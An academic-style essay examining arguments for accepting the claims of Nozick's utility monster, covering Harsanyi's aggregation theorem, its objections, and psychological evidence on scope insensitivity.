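# Arguments for accepting the utility monster's claims

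## The utility monster's claims and what it means to accept them

The utility monster is an imaginary being that gains far more welfare from any sacrifice other people make than those people lose. The American philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it in two sentences of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) as an objection to utilitarianism, the view that the right action is whichever one produces the most welfare, with everyone's welfare counting equally. Utilitarianism seems to require that everyone else be sacrificed to the monster, because each sacrifice increases total welfare, and Nozick found that unacceptable. Many readers have taken the case as a refutation of utilitarianism, but a smaller group of writers accepts some or all of the monster's claims and distrusts the reaction against them.

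Nozick's two sentences come in a discussion of how people may treat animals, and the previous page explains why the case is awkward. He pictures utilitarianism as a table. Each row is a policy, each column is an individual creature, and each cell holds the happiness that the policy would bring that creature. The utilitarian adds up every row and picks the policy with the highest sum. No column gets extra weight, whether it is a person's or a cow's, and this even-handedness is a large part of the theory's appeal. The monster is one more column with enormous numbers in it, so it ends up with everything even though its happiness gets no extra weight.

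Nozick believed in "side constraints", strict limits on what anyone may do to a person even when doing it would raise total utility. Reason's review, *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, quotes his reason, which is that "there are different individuals with separate lives", so no one may sacrifice one of them for another. He also applied the case to people, who may be "utility devourers" with respect to animals, always gaining more from killing an animal than the animal loses. He thought a morality that approved of nearly every such killing would put animals too far below us.

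### What is better and what we must do

Welfare means how well a life goes for the one who lives it. Philosophers disagree about whether it consists of pleasure, getting what one wants, or a list of goods such as knowledge and friendship. Nozick wrote of net pleasure or happiness, but the example works on any of these accounts as long as one being can have vastly more welfare than others do.

Totalism is the view that one outcome is better than another if and only if it contains more total welfare. Total utilitarianism adds to this ranking a duty to always bring about the best available outcome. Nozick's description of the table includes both the ranking and the duty, since he says the theory "evaluates" each policy by its sum and then "directs us" to the one with the largest.

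People often believe that an outcome would be better without always requiring themselves to pursue it. The writer Sam Harris, who defends a morality based on the well-being of conscious creatures, discusses buying his daughter a birthday present while other girls suffer for lack of money. In *Response to Critics of The Moral Landscape*, Harris (2011) says that a world with the greatest possible well-being would be better, but that he does not demand that he pursue it at every opportunity. One may find this too lenient, but it is not a contradiction.

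### A hundred people and one monster

Take a world with 100 people, one monster and 100 units of resources. A person gets one unit of welfare from each unit of resources. The monster gets 1,000, so its efficiency ratio, k, is 1,000. If the people keep everything, total welfare is 100. If the monster takes everything, it is 100,000. In between, when the monster has *x* units, the total is

(100 − *x*) + 1,000*x* = 100 + 999*x*.

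Each unit of resources transferred from the people to the monster adds 999 to total utility, and the first unit alone gives the monster ten times the utility that all the people together get from all their resources. The gain stays the same for every unit, so total utility is highest when the people have nothing.

A larger k increases the gain from giving the monster everything, but it doesn't change which allocation is best. With k at 1.01, the monster would still get everything, for a total of 101 against 100. Hardly anyone would call such a creature a monster, and the verdict looks worse than it does with k at 1,000, because a hundred people lose all they have for a gain of one per cent. Total utilitarianism therefore supports the monster's claims even when the gains are small, which matters for anyone who accepts those claims because the gains are so large.

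The example rests on two assumptions. The first is that a tenth unit does as much good as a first. In *A Bestiary of Utility Monsters*, Barta (2021) uses the term "universal monster" for a being that would gain more from the next unit than anyone else in every situation, and the monster here is one. Real people value their last remaining loaf more than a tenth. If someone's last remaining unit were worth 2,000 to them, maximizing total welfare would leave them that unit. The second assumption is that one being's welfare can be compared with another's. The philosopher Daniel Hausman denies this, and without such comparisons there is no total to maximize, and so no utility monster. But then we also have no grounds for saying that a dying patient needs the doctor more than a patient with a sprain, and Barta replies that practical life forces us to compare anyway.

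### Four claims

The monster makes more than one claim, and a person can grant some and refuse others.

The value claim is that the outcome with 100,000 units of welfare is better than the outcome with 100. This follows from totalism. Suppose the two outcomes were on two planets that nobody could reach. Someone who believes in side constraints could agree that the monster's planet is better and still refuse to harm even one person to make our own planet resemble it.

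The allocation claim concerns resources that nobody yet owns. If the hundred people already have enough to live on and a further 100 units turn up, the claim is that all 100 should go to the monster. A person who grants the value claim might still want to divide the units into 101 equal shares, on the ground that everyone present is equally entitled to them. That division yields about 1,089 units of welfare, nearly 99,000 fewer than giving everything to the monster. Someone who thinks equal shares matter in themselves can consistently accept this large loss.

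Now suppose that the people own the 100 units, one each, and that each person needs their unit to stay alive. Under the sacrifice claim, they must give these units up. Each transfer still adds 999, so a total utilitarian has no basic reason to treat this case differently from the one in which the units were found unowned. Many moral theories do provide a reason, because they hold, as Shulman and Bostrom (2020) observe in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, that giving away one's own goods is admirable but optional and that giving away other people's is wrong. On such a theory, the monster may be entitled to unowned goods before anyone else, but not to goods that people already own.

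The creation claim is that we ought to create the monster if it does not exist yet. For a totalist the case is as strong as before, because a world with the monster can contain 100,000 units and a world without it only 100. But if the hundred people decline to build it, they let nobody down. The philosopher Jan Narveson held that morality "is about making people happy, not making happy people", and someone who agrees with him could feed an existing monster but refuse to build one. Being willing to feed a monster may even be a reason not to build one. The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues along these lines that we have reason not to create superior beings, because we would owe them too much once they existed.

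Accepting one of the claims does not always require accepting all the earlier ones. A person could favour building the monster and promise it every unowned resource, but forbid anyone to touch the hundred people's holdings. That person would accept the creation claim but not the sacrifice claim. Total utilitarianism implies all four claims, at least where the example's figures hold and nothing else is at stake. Full acceptance means accepting all four, at least under those conditions. Partial acceptance means accepting only some of them, or granting the monster only a share of the resources.

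### Gaining more and counting for more

Shulman and Bostrom consider "utility monster" a pejorative name for a being that might have done nothing wrong, and they replace it with two terms. A super-beneficiary is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into its own welfare. Their examples are digital minds, which might think thousands of times faster than people or feel pleasures that no human brain can produce. A super-patient has superhuman moral status, so its interests count for more than equally strong human interests.

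In the example, a super-beneficiary gets 1,000 units of welfare from one unit of resources, and each unit of welfare counts once. A super-patient might get only one unit of welfare from the same resources, as a person does, but that unit would count 1,000 times. Totalism as defined above counts each unit of welfare once. If the monster were only a super-patient, total welfare would therefore be 100 whoever held the resources, and totalism would give no reason to prefer the monster.

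Philosophers disagree about whether super-patients are possible. Shelly Kagan argues that moral status depends on psychological capacities, and if these can exceed the human level, then status presumably can too. Others hold that human beings have full moral status and that nothing can have more. A defender of the super-beneficiary doesn't have to settle this dispute, because they need only the weaker premise that each unit of the monster's welfare counts as much as a unit of ours. Nozick's monster is a super-beneficiary, since it gains more but does not count for more.

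### Who accepts the conclusion

Harris accepts the monster's claims most plainly. *15 Years On* (Van der Merwe, 2025) reports that, in a note to *The Moral Landscape* (2010), he says it would be ethical to sacrifice us to creatures that gain far more by devouring us than we lose. Harris adds that such otherworldly cases have little bearing on actual moral problems, and that Nozick overlooked the psychological damage the arrangement would do to society. The point about damage is weaker than it looks, because fear and grief also count in the sum, and in the example they would have to lower the hundred people's welfare by 99,900 units before the total favoured them. It is also unclear how much Harris's answer commits him to, since "ethical" may mean permissible or obligatory. His later remarks about the birthday present suggest that he holds the value claim more firmly than any duty to act on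 it.

Richard Yetter Chappell's *Negative Utility Monsters* (2021) defends a different monster much more fully. Chappell imagines a being in immense and lasting agony, which any resource would relieve far more than it would help anyone else. He finds it "very plausibly correct" to give this being every resource that nobody owns, which is the allocation claim. He calls the utilitarian verdict that we should also take what people already hold, even if they die as a result, much less obviously correct but still defensible. He does not extend this defence to Nozick's happy monster, because he doubts, as Derek Parfit did, that anyone can really imagine it. His case also doesn't support the creation claim, since nobody has reason to create a being in agony just to relieve it.

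Barta thinks that outright acceptance is too demanding to be the default reply, and he distinguishes monsters by whether their appetites end. He doesn't object to giants who get twice as much nourishment from a pound of food as small people do and are then full. He wants to exclude the universal monster, which never fills up and leaves everyone else with nothing.

Other writers come close to accepting the monster's claims without saying that they do. Shulman and Bostrom argue that simple utilitarianism implies humanity should hand everything over and perish once it is no longer useful, but they recommend a compromise. Tännsjö (2002), in *Why we ought to accept the repugnant conclusion*, defends a related result of totalism, which says that for any large population of very happy people, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. Adding up welfare in the same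 way also yields the value claim about the monster, but defending the repugnant conclusion in print does not amount to accepting that claim. None of these writers defends all four claims for Nozick's monster. So far, full acceptance is more an implication of total utilitarianism than a position anyone has set out and held.

### Two kinds of argument

A direct argument for acceptance derives the monster's claims from principles that seem plausible before considering the monster, such as that more welfare is better than less and that equal amounts count equally whoever has them. Nozick saw the limits of this kind of argument. He asks what principle could allow killing an animal for the pleasure of eating it but forbid smashing a cow's head for the pleasure of swinging a baseball bat where the cow happens to stand. A reader who finds no such principle knows that their beliefs conflict, he says,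 but not which one to drop, and might decide that swinging the bat is all right after all. Similarly, someone who sees that plausible principles imply the monster's claims can either accept those claims or give up one of the principles.

Debunking arguments aim to show that an intuition comes from an unreliable process. If they succeed, the intuition should carry little weight in moral reasoning (Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill 2023, *Objections to Utilitarianism and Responses*). For example, if people recoil from the monster only because 100,000 units of welfare feel to them much like 200, their recoil is poor evidence that the monster's world is worse.

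A successful debunking argument removes an objection to totalism but doesn't show that totalism is true, so anyone who defends accepting the monster's claims also needs a direct argument. The conviction that more welfare is better than less is also an intuition. If the same process produces both that conviction and our horror at the monster, the debunking argument discredits both.

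## The argument from impartial concern for everyone's welfare

Utilitarians added up welfare for well over a century before anyone gave a good reason for doing so. Jeremy Bentham said to sum the good and bad tendencies of an act over everyone it affects, but the philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, finds no attempt in his work to justify this. The economist John Harsanyi gave a justification in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). He proved that if a moral ranking of risky choices is consistent and depends only on what is good for individuals, it must rank outcomes by a sum. This is the strongest direct argument for accepting the monster's claims, because its premises don't refer to sums or utility monsters, and many people would accept them before seeing what they imply.

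### Premises about risk

Harsanyi's theorem concerns prospects. A prospect is a list of possible outcomes, with the probability of each. In expected utility theory, the standard theory of how to rank prospects, every outcome has a number called its utility. We multiply each outcome's utility by its probability and add the results, and the prospect with the higher total is better.

The numbers come from the ranking. Suppose dying tomorrow has a utility of 0 for Ann and living to ninety has a utility of 1. If living to sixty is as good for her as a 70 per cent chance of reaching ninety and a 30 per cent chance of dying tomorrow, then living to sixty has a utility of 0.7. Any ranking that obeys four axioms yields such numbers. The most disputed axiom, independence, requires that mixing the same chance of a third prospect into two others does not change which is better.

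The theorem takes a fixed group of *n* individuals and assumes that expected utility theory holds for each of them. Prospect *p* is at least as good for individual *i* as prospect *q* exactly when

E*p*(*u*ᵢ) ≥ E*q*(*u*ᵢ),

where *u*ᵢ is that individual's utility and E*p* is the expected value under *p*. The theorem also assumes that expected utility theory holds for the moral ranking, so that *p* is at least as good overall as *q* exactly when E*p*(*W*) ≥ E*q*(*W*), where *W* is moral utility.

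A principle called ex ante Pareto connects the two kinds of ranking. If *p* is at least as good as *q* for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. "Ex ante" means that we compare the prospects before anyone knows how the chances will turn out. From these premises it follows that

*W* = *a*₁*u*₁ + *a*₂*u*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ,

where every *a*ᵢ is a positive weight. (A constant could be added, but it would not affect any comparison.)

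### Why the moral ranking is a sum

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof that needs little mathematics. Here is a version with two individuals, Ann and the monster. We set every utility to zero for the outcome in which neither gets anything. Something good, *x*, might happen to Ann, and something good, *y*, might happen to the monster.

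Now compare two coin tosses. In the joint toss, heads brings both *x* and *y*, and tails brings neither. In the split toss, heads brings *x* to Ann and nothing to the monster, while tails brings *y* to the monster and nothing to Ann. Ann has an even chance of *x* in both tosses, and the monster has an even chance of *y* in both. The tosses are therefore equally good for each of them, and by ex ante Pareto they are equally good overall. Their expected moral utilities must be equal:

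½*W*(*x*, *y*) + ½ · 0 = ½*W*(*x*, 0) + ½*W*(0, *y*).

Multiplying by two gives *W*(*x*, *y*) = *W*(*x*, 0) + *W*(0, *y*). The moral value of the two good things happening together is the sum of their values when each happens alone.

The other step connects these values to the individuals' own utilities. When a choice affects only Ann, ex ante Pareto requires the moral ranking of both gambles and certain outcomes to match the ranking of what is good for her. Two utility scales that rank every gamble the same way can differ only in their zero and unit, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. The zeros already match, so *W*(*x*, 0) is Ann's utility multiplied by some positive number *a*. By the same reasoning, *W*(0, *y*) is the monster's utility multiplied by some positive number *b*, and *W* is the sum of the two. The steps are the same with more individuals.

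The proof uses an outcome in which Ann and the monster both get what they want, even if there aren't enough resources for both. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk don't consider this a problem, since a moral theory can rank outcomes that are merely possible.

### Equal weights

So far, the sum gives us no reason to favour the monster. The unit of a utility scale is arbitrary, so we could multiply all the monster's utilities by 1,000 and divide its weight by 1,000 without changing *W*. We also can't discover the monster's efficiency ratio by watching it gamble. If Ann and the monster each value every unit of resources as much as the one before, they will accept the same bets whether the monster gets 1,000 units of welfare from each unit or only one. To say that it gets 1,000 times as much as Ann, we need an independent way to compare their welfare.

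Suppose we have one. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk then add a principle of impartiality, on which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of welfare. For example, an outcome with Ann at 1 and the monster at 1,000 is as good as one with Ann at 1,000 and the monster at 1. For this to hold at every level, a given level of welfare must add the same amount to *W* whoever has it, apart from a constant, so everyone's weight is equal. Greaves defends Harsanyi on other points but agrees that, without some such addition, Harsanyi has established only a weighted sum.

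Whether the monster should get everything depends on how much weight its welfare receives. If its weight were 1/1,000, its 100,000 units of welfare would add only 100 to the sum, and giving it everything would be no better than letting the hundred people keep what they have. In *Other-centered ethics and Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, Holden Karnofsky imagines a framework in which one person's utilities are 1,000 times as large as another's, and says he would set the first person's weight at 1/1,000. This is sensible when the large numbers result from an arbitrary choice of scale. But if the monster really gets 1,000 times as much welfare, the adjustment counts its welfare for less than ours, and a defender of the monster can ask for a justification.

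### Not knowing who one will be

Harsanyi also had a more intuitive argument, which he first published in 1953. It involves a self-interested observer who has an equal chance of being anyone, and who would take on that individual's tastes and traits along with their place. Harsanyi held that one outcome is better than another exactly when a rational observer in this position would prefer it.

In the example there are 101 parties. If the monster takes everything, the observer's expected welfare is

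(1/101) × 100,000 + (100/101) × 0 ≈ 990.

If the people keep everything, it is

(100/101) × 1 + (1/101) × 0 ≈ 0.99.

An observer who maximises expected welfare therefore chooses the monster's world, despite a 99 per cent chance of ending up with nothing.

Karnofsky has a gentler example that doesn't require anyone to imagine being someone else. Four people care only about money and value every dollar equally. They can have $2,000 each, or one can have $6,000 and the others $1,000 each. If a fair lottery picks the winner, each person can expect $2,250, so all four prefer the lottery to equal shares. Now suppose we choose the winner ourselves. If it makes no moral difference who wins, each possible result is as good as the lottery. Each is therefore better than equal shares, even though three people end up with less.

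The monster's case lacks this kind of unanimity. If the 101 parties drew lots for all 100 units of resources, each person would have a 1 in 101 chance of 100 units of welfare. That chance is worth about 0.99 units, slightly less than the one unit each person already has, so all hundred people would refuse. They would agree only if offered a chance of being the monster, not just of receiving its resources.

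Grant, Kajii and colleagues distinguish these as identity lotteries, which determine who the observer will be, and outcome lotteries, which determine what happens. They show that Harsanyi's utilitarianism follows if the observer must be indifferent between the two kinds of lottery, but that such an observer has to ignore both fairness and differences in people's attitudes to risk. The hundred people can accept that the observer would choose the monster's world and still object that they never had the observer's chance of being the monster. Harsanyi would reply that this chance makes the observer impartial, since people who already know they are not the monster have an interest in the answer.

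### Utility legions

Karnofsky focuses less on utility monsters than on what he calls utility legions, groups so large that a modest benefit to each member outweighs everything else, although no member gains an unusual amount. His examples include the hundreds of millions of people who could benefit from a $5 bednet against malaria, the billions of animals on factory farms, and the people who will exist only if humanity avoids extinction. Many people think one bednet is well worth buying but wouldn't value a million bednets a million times as much. Harsanyi's theorem rules out this pattern of valuation when the recipients are alike and gain equally.

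Karnofsky argues for this with an example about headaches. Suppose that sparing Ann an hour's headache is worth giving Ben a pinprick. Some tiny risk of death, say one in a billion, is no worse for Ben than a certain pinprick, so sparing Ann the headache is also worth exposing Ben to that risk. Now take a billion people with headaches like Ann's. Curing one of them at random gives each a one-in-a-billion chance of a cure, and so does a one-in-a-billion chance of curing all of them at once. By ex ante Pareto these are equally good, so a one-in-a-billion chance of curing everyone is worth a one-in-a-billion risk of Ben's death. Since the odds are the same on both sides, curing a billion headaches is worth Ben's life.

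Many people will find this conclusion as hard to accept as the monster's claims, but it is hard to say which step is wrong, because we impose tiny risks of death on one another for small benefits every time we drive to the shops.

The same total welfare could be spread across a legion of 1,000 ordinary people who can share resources without using them up, so that each unit of resources gives each person one unit of welfare. If the legion receives all 100 units, its total welfare is 100,000, the same as the monster's. Anyone who adds up the legion's benefits but not the monster's needs to explain why it matters that the monster's welfare falls within a single life. Karnofsky regards the monster as a mostly theoretical difficulty and knows of no controversial real-world position that requires utilitarians to sacrifice the many for the few.

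### How high welfare must go

Karnofsky claims that anyone who maximises a weighted sum has to accept that utility monsters are possible. He reasons that if every other number in the sum is fixed, some value of the monster's utility is high enough to outweigh them all. The philosopher Jacob Nebel, in a comment on Karnofsky's essay, replied that this requires an assumption beyond Harsanyi's premises, such as that utilities are unbounded. A sum can include the monster's utility even if that utility isn't enormous in any outcome.

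Nebel is right, and the point matters a great deal. Let a person's utility be 1 − *e*^(−*w*), where *w* is their welfare and *e* is about 2.718. Utility always rises with welfare but never reaches 1. This formula is consistent with all of Harsanyi's premises and with impartiality. If the people keep everything, each has a utility of about 0.63 and the total is about 63. If the monster takes everything, the total is just under 1. Accepting the theorem and giving everyone's utility equal weight can therefore lead to a firm rejection of the monster's claims.

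The defender of the monster doesn't need utility to be unbounded. In the example, the monster's gain only has to exceed the hundred people's combined loss of 100, and against eight billion people it would have to exceed eight billion times the average loss. Assuming a ceiling is safer, because unbounded utility causes trouble for the theory of choice that Harsanyi relies on. Another commenter on Karnofsky's essay cites the St Petersburg lottery, which offers a half chance of 2 units, a quarter chance of 4, an eighth chance of 8 and so on forever. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected utility, which is therefore infinite. Every prize is finite, so the winner would always pay to exchange it for another draw, and would do so again after the next one. A monster whose utility has a very high but finite limit avoids this problem.

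### Whether the utilities measure welfare

The formula just used makes utility level off as welfare rises, and the economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark object that nothing in Harsanyi's proof rules this out. They grant that a person's utility rises whenever their welfare does, but the proof doesn't show that it rises in proportion. If it doesn't, a sum of utilities is not a sum of welfare. For example, if utility is the square root of welfare, gains count for more when they go to people who are badly off, which is prioritarianism rather than utilitarianism. The monster's world still has a higher total than the people's world under this formula, about 316 to 100.

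One can get from Harsanyi's sum to total welfare by assuming what the philosopher John Broome calls Bernoulli's hypothesis. On this hypothesis, one prospect is at least as good for someone as another exactly when its expected welfare for them is at least as high. This implies that keeping one's present welfare is no better than tossing a coin to double it or lose it all, which few people with good lives would accept.

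Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest an indirect defence of risk neutrality. Given impartiality, everyone has the same utility scale, so there must be one correct attitude to risk for everyone. Neutrality is the least arbitrary candidate because it treats gains and losses symmetrically. This is a fairly weak reason to weigh against the coin toss.

Greaves has a more ambitious reply. She argues that before decision theory, people could say that one life was better than another, but had not settled precisely what it meant for one gain in welfare to be twice as large as another. Similarly, we can't say whether a cubic box "twice as big" needs a doorway twice as wide until we settle whether "twice as big" refers to side length or volume. Harsanyi was therefore free to use gambles to define the size of a gain. If a 1 in 1,000 chance of one gain is exactly as good for someone as a smaller gain for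 certain, then the first gain is 1,000 times as large as the second. On this usage, utility is proportional to welfare by definition, and Sen and Weymark's objection is a dispute about words.

This reply defends adding up welfare, but it somewhat weakens the monster's case. If everyone's welfare has equal weight, the statement that the monster gains 1,000 times as much as Ann now implies that a 1 in 1,000 chance of the monster's gain is as good overall as the certainty of Ann's. Someone who rejects that implication can deny that the monster gains so much, instead of having to say that its welfare counts for less. The value claim becomes very hard to resist for a genuine utility monster, but it also becomes harder to establish that a particular being is one.

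### Fair chances

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected that the moral ranking should not obey expected utility theory. Suppose we can give one unit of welfare to Ann or to Ben, and the two outcomes are equally good. The theory's independence axiom then implies that tossing a coin between them is as good as giving the unit to Ann. But the coin toss seems fairer, because it gives Ben a chance.

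A utilitarian can answer that if Ben minds being passed over, his resentment lowers his welfare, and we should have included that in the outcomes. If he doesn't mind, either procedure leaves one of them with a unit and the other with nothing. The preference for a toss can also be unstable. Once the coin has favoured Ann, we are again about to give her the unit outright, so the same reasoning favours a second toss to give Ben another chance. Diamond's supporters can reply that Ben has already had his chance and that we owe him only one. That seems reasonable, but it makes the ranking depend on the chances people used to have as well as on the welfare they end up with.

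Diamond's objection does little to help the hundred people. If all 101 parties drew lots for the resources, expected total welfare would be the same as under equal shares, about one per cent of the total in the monster's world. Fair chances would have to be worth an extraordinary amount to justify the lottery. Someone who agrees with Diamond can also grant that the monster's world is better than the people's world, since this compares two certain outcomes, though they can't use Harsanyi's proof to show it.

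Another objection from fairness concerns the two coin tosses in the proof. People who care about equality may prefer the joint toss, because Ann and the monster then both win or both lose, whereas in the split toss one wins and the other loses. They therefore reject ex ante Pareto. Utilitarians reply by adding a small benefit for both parties to the split toss. The split toss now gives both Ann and the monster better prospects, yet someone who cares enough about equality would still impose the joint toss on them. Whether that is objectionable depends on whether equality can matter even when it gives everyone worse prospects.

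Utilitarians who would rather avoid arguments about risk can use Harsanyi's separability theorem, which doesn't involve probabilities. It assumes that when two outcomes differ only for two people, which is better doesn't depend on how everyone else fares. With some technical premises, this also implies that outcomes are ranked by a sum across people. But without gambles, attitudes to risk can no longer help show that what is summed is welfare.

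### Separate lives

Nozick objected that people have separate lives, and John Rawls made a similar objection in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls thought utilitarians wrongly apply to a whole society a way of choosing that is sensible for one person. When Ann has a tooth pulled, she suffers today and benefits tomorrow. When a hundred people starve for the monster, the monster benefits and they get nothing in return.

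Utilitarians can reply that the aggregation theorem does not treat society as one person. Each individual has their own utility scale, and ex ante Pareto makes the moral ranking depend on what is good for each of them. Harsanyi valued the principle because it excluded "the separate interests of a superindividual state". The impartial-observer argument is more vulnerable to Rawls's objection because it requires one chooser to treat 101 lives as their own possible futures.

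I think this answers the charge of merging people but not the complaint about compensation. Ex ante Pareto applies directly only where nobody's interests conflict, and the hundred people's interests conflict sharply with the monster's. The theorem covers such cases because it also assumes that the moral ranking is complete and that sufficiently small risks of a bad outcome are worth taking for a better one. Together these assumptions imply some rate of exchange between Ann's losses and the monster's gains. Someone who believes in separate lives can deny that such a rate exists. But if no gain to other people could make Ann's death worthwhile, it is hard to see why we may send out an ambulance that has a one-in-a-billion chance of killing her.

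The theorem also excludes promises and property from the ranking unless they make a difference to someone's welfare. Karnofsky shows how with two choices:

| What happens | Person A's utility | Person B's utility |
|---|---|---|
| A breaks a promise to B | 50 | 10 |
| A keeps the promise | 10 | 20 |
| A keeps an object they both found | 49.9 | 10 |
| B keeps the object | 10.1 | 20 |

Most people who consider only the found object would let A have it, since A gains so much more. But breaking the promise is slightly better for A than having the object, and no worse for B. Letting B keep the object is also slightly better for A than keeping the promise, and no worse for B. By the Pareto principle, anyone who would give A the object must therefore rank breaking the promise above keeping it. Karnofsky doubts this result because he is more confident that breaking promises is wrong than that it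 tends to have bad consequences.

The same reasoning applies if we replace the promise with the hundred people's ownership of their resources. If it is better for the monster to have resources that nobody owns, it is also better for it to have resources that people own, provided everyone's welfare is the same in both cases. Anyone who thinks ownership affects which outcome is better has to reject ex ante Pareto.

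### From a better outcome to a duty

Both of Harsanyi's main theorems assume a fixed population. They can still be used to rank outcomes in which people die for the monster, because those people exist in every outcome and have shorter lives in some of them. But the creation claim compares a world of 100 people with a world of 100 people and a monster, and ex ante Pareto cannot rank these unless existing can be better or worse for the monster than never existing. Karnofsky considers including every possible person in the group from the start, but he thinks nobody has yet found a satisfying way to handle populations of different sizes.

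The theorems also give no reason to prefer total welfare to average welfare. With a fixed population, the choice doesn't matter, because dividing every total by 101 leaves the ranking unchanged. But if 900 new people with half a unit of welfare each joined the original hundred, total welfare would rise from 100 to 550 while the average fell from 1 to 0.55. A totalist needs a separate argument that this is an improvement, and one for the creation claim as well.

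For a fixed population, the argument supports the value claim if welfare is comparable between individuals, everyone's welfare has equal weight, the utilities in Harsanyi's sum are proportional to welfare, and the monster gains more than everyone else loses in total. Under these conditions, the outcome in which the monster receives the resources is better, whether or not somebody already owns them.

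None of the premises concerns what anyone has to do. The duty that total utilitarianism adds to totalism, which Greaves calls maximising consequentialism, needs its own defence. The allocation and sacrifice claims follow once that duty is added, if nothing else is at stake. But one can reject the duty, or limit what duty may demand of people. Karnofsky is sympathetic to a view on which utilitarian reasoning governs large-scale philanthropy, where few other obligations apply, but not whether to keep a promise. A philanthropist who held that view could give the monster their whole budget without thinking that anyone else had to give up their dinner.

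## The argument that we cannot feel large quantities

Harsanyi's premises give people a reason to accept the value claim, but most readers of Nozick go on feeling that the monster's world is worse. Defenders of the monster often blame this feeling on a weakness that psychologists call scope insensitivity. When the quantity at stake changes, people's judgements of its value change only slightly or stay the same. One can build a debunking argument on this weakness:

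1. Our judgements of how good or bad something is respond weakly to how much of it there is.
2. The monster's case turns on an extreme quantity. The monster gets 100,000 units of welfare from resources that give a hundred people 100.
3. So we would probably react in much the same way whether or not the monster's gain was large enough to make its world better.
4. A reaction that would be the same either way is poor evidence about which world is better.

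The fourth step is hard to fault, because a response that stays the same when the quantity changes can't help us judge quantities. Experiments can test the first step. The third step is the weak one, because a faint response to quantity doesn't show what people would think if they felt the quantity properly.

### Payments for birds and lakes

The experiments grew out of a dispute about how to put a price on nature. In a contingent valuation survey, economists ask people what they would pay for something not sold in shops, such as a cleaner lake. The economist Richard Carson, in *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, traces the worry that answers barely reflect quantity to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. In 1986 Kahneman presented a graph showing that people would pay little more to clean up every lake in Ontario than to clean up those in Muskoka, a small part of the province. He thought the respondents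 were expressing an ideology rather than naming a price. Someone can favour clean lakes just as strongly whether there are fifty or fifty thousand.

The most famous test followed the Exxon Valdez oil spill off Alaska in March 1989. Exxon expected officials to use contingent valuation to work out what it owed, and hired a team at the Research Triangle Institute to examine the method. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) asked people in shopping malls what they would pay to prevent the deaths of migratory waterfowl. Different versions of the questionnaire mentioned 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds, and the average offers were about $80, $78 and $88 respectively. A hundredfold increase in the number of birds raised the average offer by a tenth.

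Exxon stood to gain from a result like this. Kevin Boyle, a member of the team, writes in a later foreword that the company had no influence on what they studied or how.

People might give such answers even if they can grasp the numbers. The respondents may have treated the question as a request for a donation, and many people give the same amount to any good cause. They may have been paying for the pleasant feeling of having helped, or they may have had only so much to spend on wildlife. *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods* (Baron and Greene, 1996) reports 11 experiments that tested these explanations. The experiments covered insensitivity to a stated number, as with the birds, and two related effects. People offer less for a good if they have first put a price on something larger that includes it. They also offer less for two goods together than the sum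 of their separate offers, as if someone would give $30 for each of two forests but only $35 for both.

The results generally went against all three innocent explanations. They fitted the idea that people attend to the type of good at stake, which is prominent in the question, and neglect how much of it there is. One experiment also suggested that people think only of the good in front of them and forget others of the same type.

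This helps the monster's defenders. If small budgets had explained the effect, it would not have applied to opinions about Nozick's monster, because people don't spend money to form them. But a habit of attending to the type of thing and neglecting the amount could easily affect those opinions too. People might react to the vivid idea of others starving so that something else can feast, and neglect a figure like "100,000 units".

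But people don't neglect quantity in every setting. Kahneman argued that earlier researchers had missed the effect because each of their respondents valued both the smaller good and the larger one. Someone who sees both amounts is much more likely to notice that the larger should be worth more, and anyone who reads about the monster sees both worlds described. Carson, who has long defended contingent valuation, argues that well-designed surveys often find that people offer more for larger goods, even when separate groups value each amount. The striking insensitivity in the bird study may therefore not be typical.

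Feelings are probably less sensitive to numbers than considered answers are. Caviola and Greene write in *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism* that saving 1,000 lives feels about the same as saving 10, when it ought to feel a hundred times better. But numbers do affect people's answers when researchers ask them directly to compare populations. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2024) reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants on how people combine the welfare of many individuals. People prefer more happy individuals to fewer when everyone is equally happy. They may also prefer 1,000 extremely happy people to 100,000 who are half as happy, apparently because they look at the average, although they do this less after careful reflection.

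Someone who goes by averages takes quantity into account, but by a rule that a totalist thinks is wrong. Averaging can't explain why people recoil from the monster, because the monster's world also has by far the higher average.

### Treating welfare like money

Another experiment comes much closer to Nozick's example because its subjects judged distributions of utility itself. Greene and Baron (2001), in *Intuitions about declining marginal utility*, began with goods that people understand, money and years of life. Both usually have declining marginal utility, meaning that each additional unit does less good than the one before. An extra $1,000, for example, helps someone with nothing far more than it helps a millionaire.

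In two studies, subjects judged how desirable various distributions of money or life expectancy were. As expected, they were less sensitive to changes at the high end of each scale. They also rated the utility of what each individual would get, and these ratings levelled off as the amounts rose. The subjects then judged the distributions again, this time described by the utility ratings instead of by dollars or years. If the ratings already reflect the fact that extra money matters less to the rich, subjects should not adjust for it again. But their judgements levelled off as much for utility as they had for money and life expectancy.

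Suppose someone rates having nothing at 0, having $25,000 at 50 and having $100,000 at 100. The $100,000 is four times the $25,000 but gets only twice the rating, so the ratings already reflect the declining value of money. Now suppose this person compares two distributions of utility between Ann and Ben. In one, each has 50. In the other, Ann has 100 and Ben has 0. The totals are equal, so a utilitarian has no preference between them. Someone who treats utility like money will think the first 50 units are worth more than the second 50, and will prefer the even split.

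In one experiment, Greene and Baron found the same pattern with gambles. People were risk averse about utility as well as money, meaning they would give up some expected utility to avoid uncertainty.

Greene and Baron call this an overextension of a reasonable heuristic. They suggest that it may explain a classic objection to utilitarianism, that adding up utility would allow some people to have far too much while others have far too little. On this account, a reader who learns that the monster has 100,000 units of welfare thinks of it as a glutton or a billionaire, for whom the last 99,000 can hardly matter. But they matter as much as the first 99,000, because each unit is by definition the same amount of welfare.

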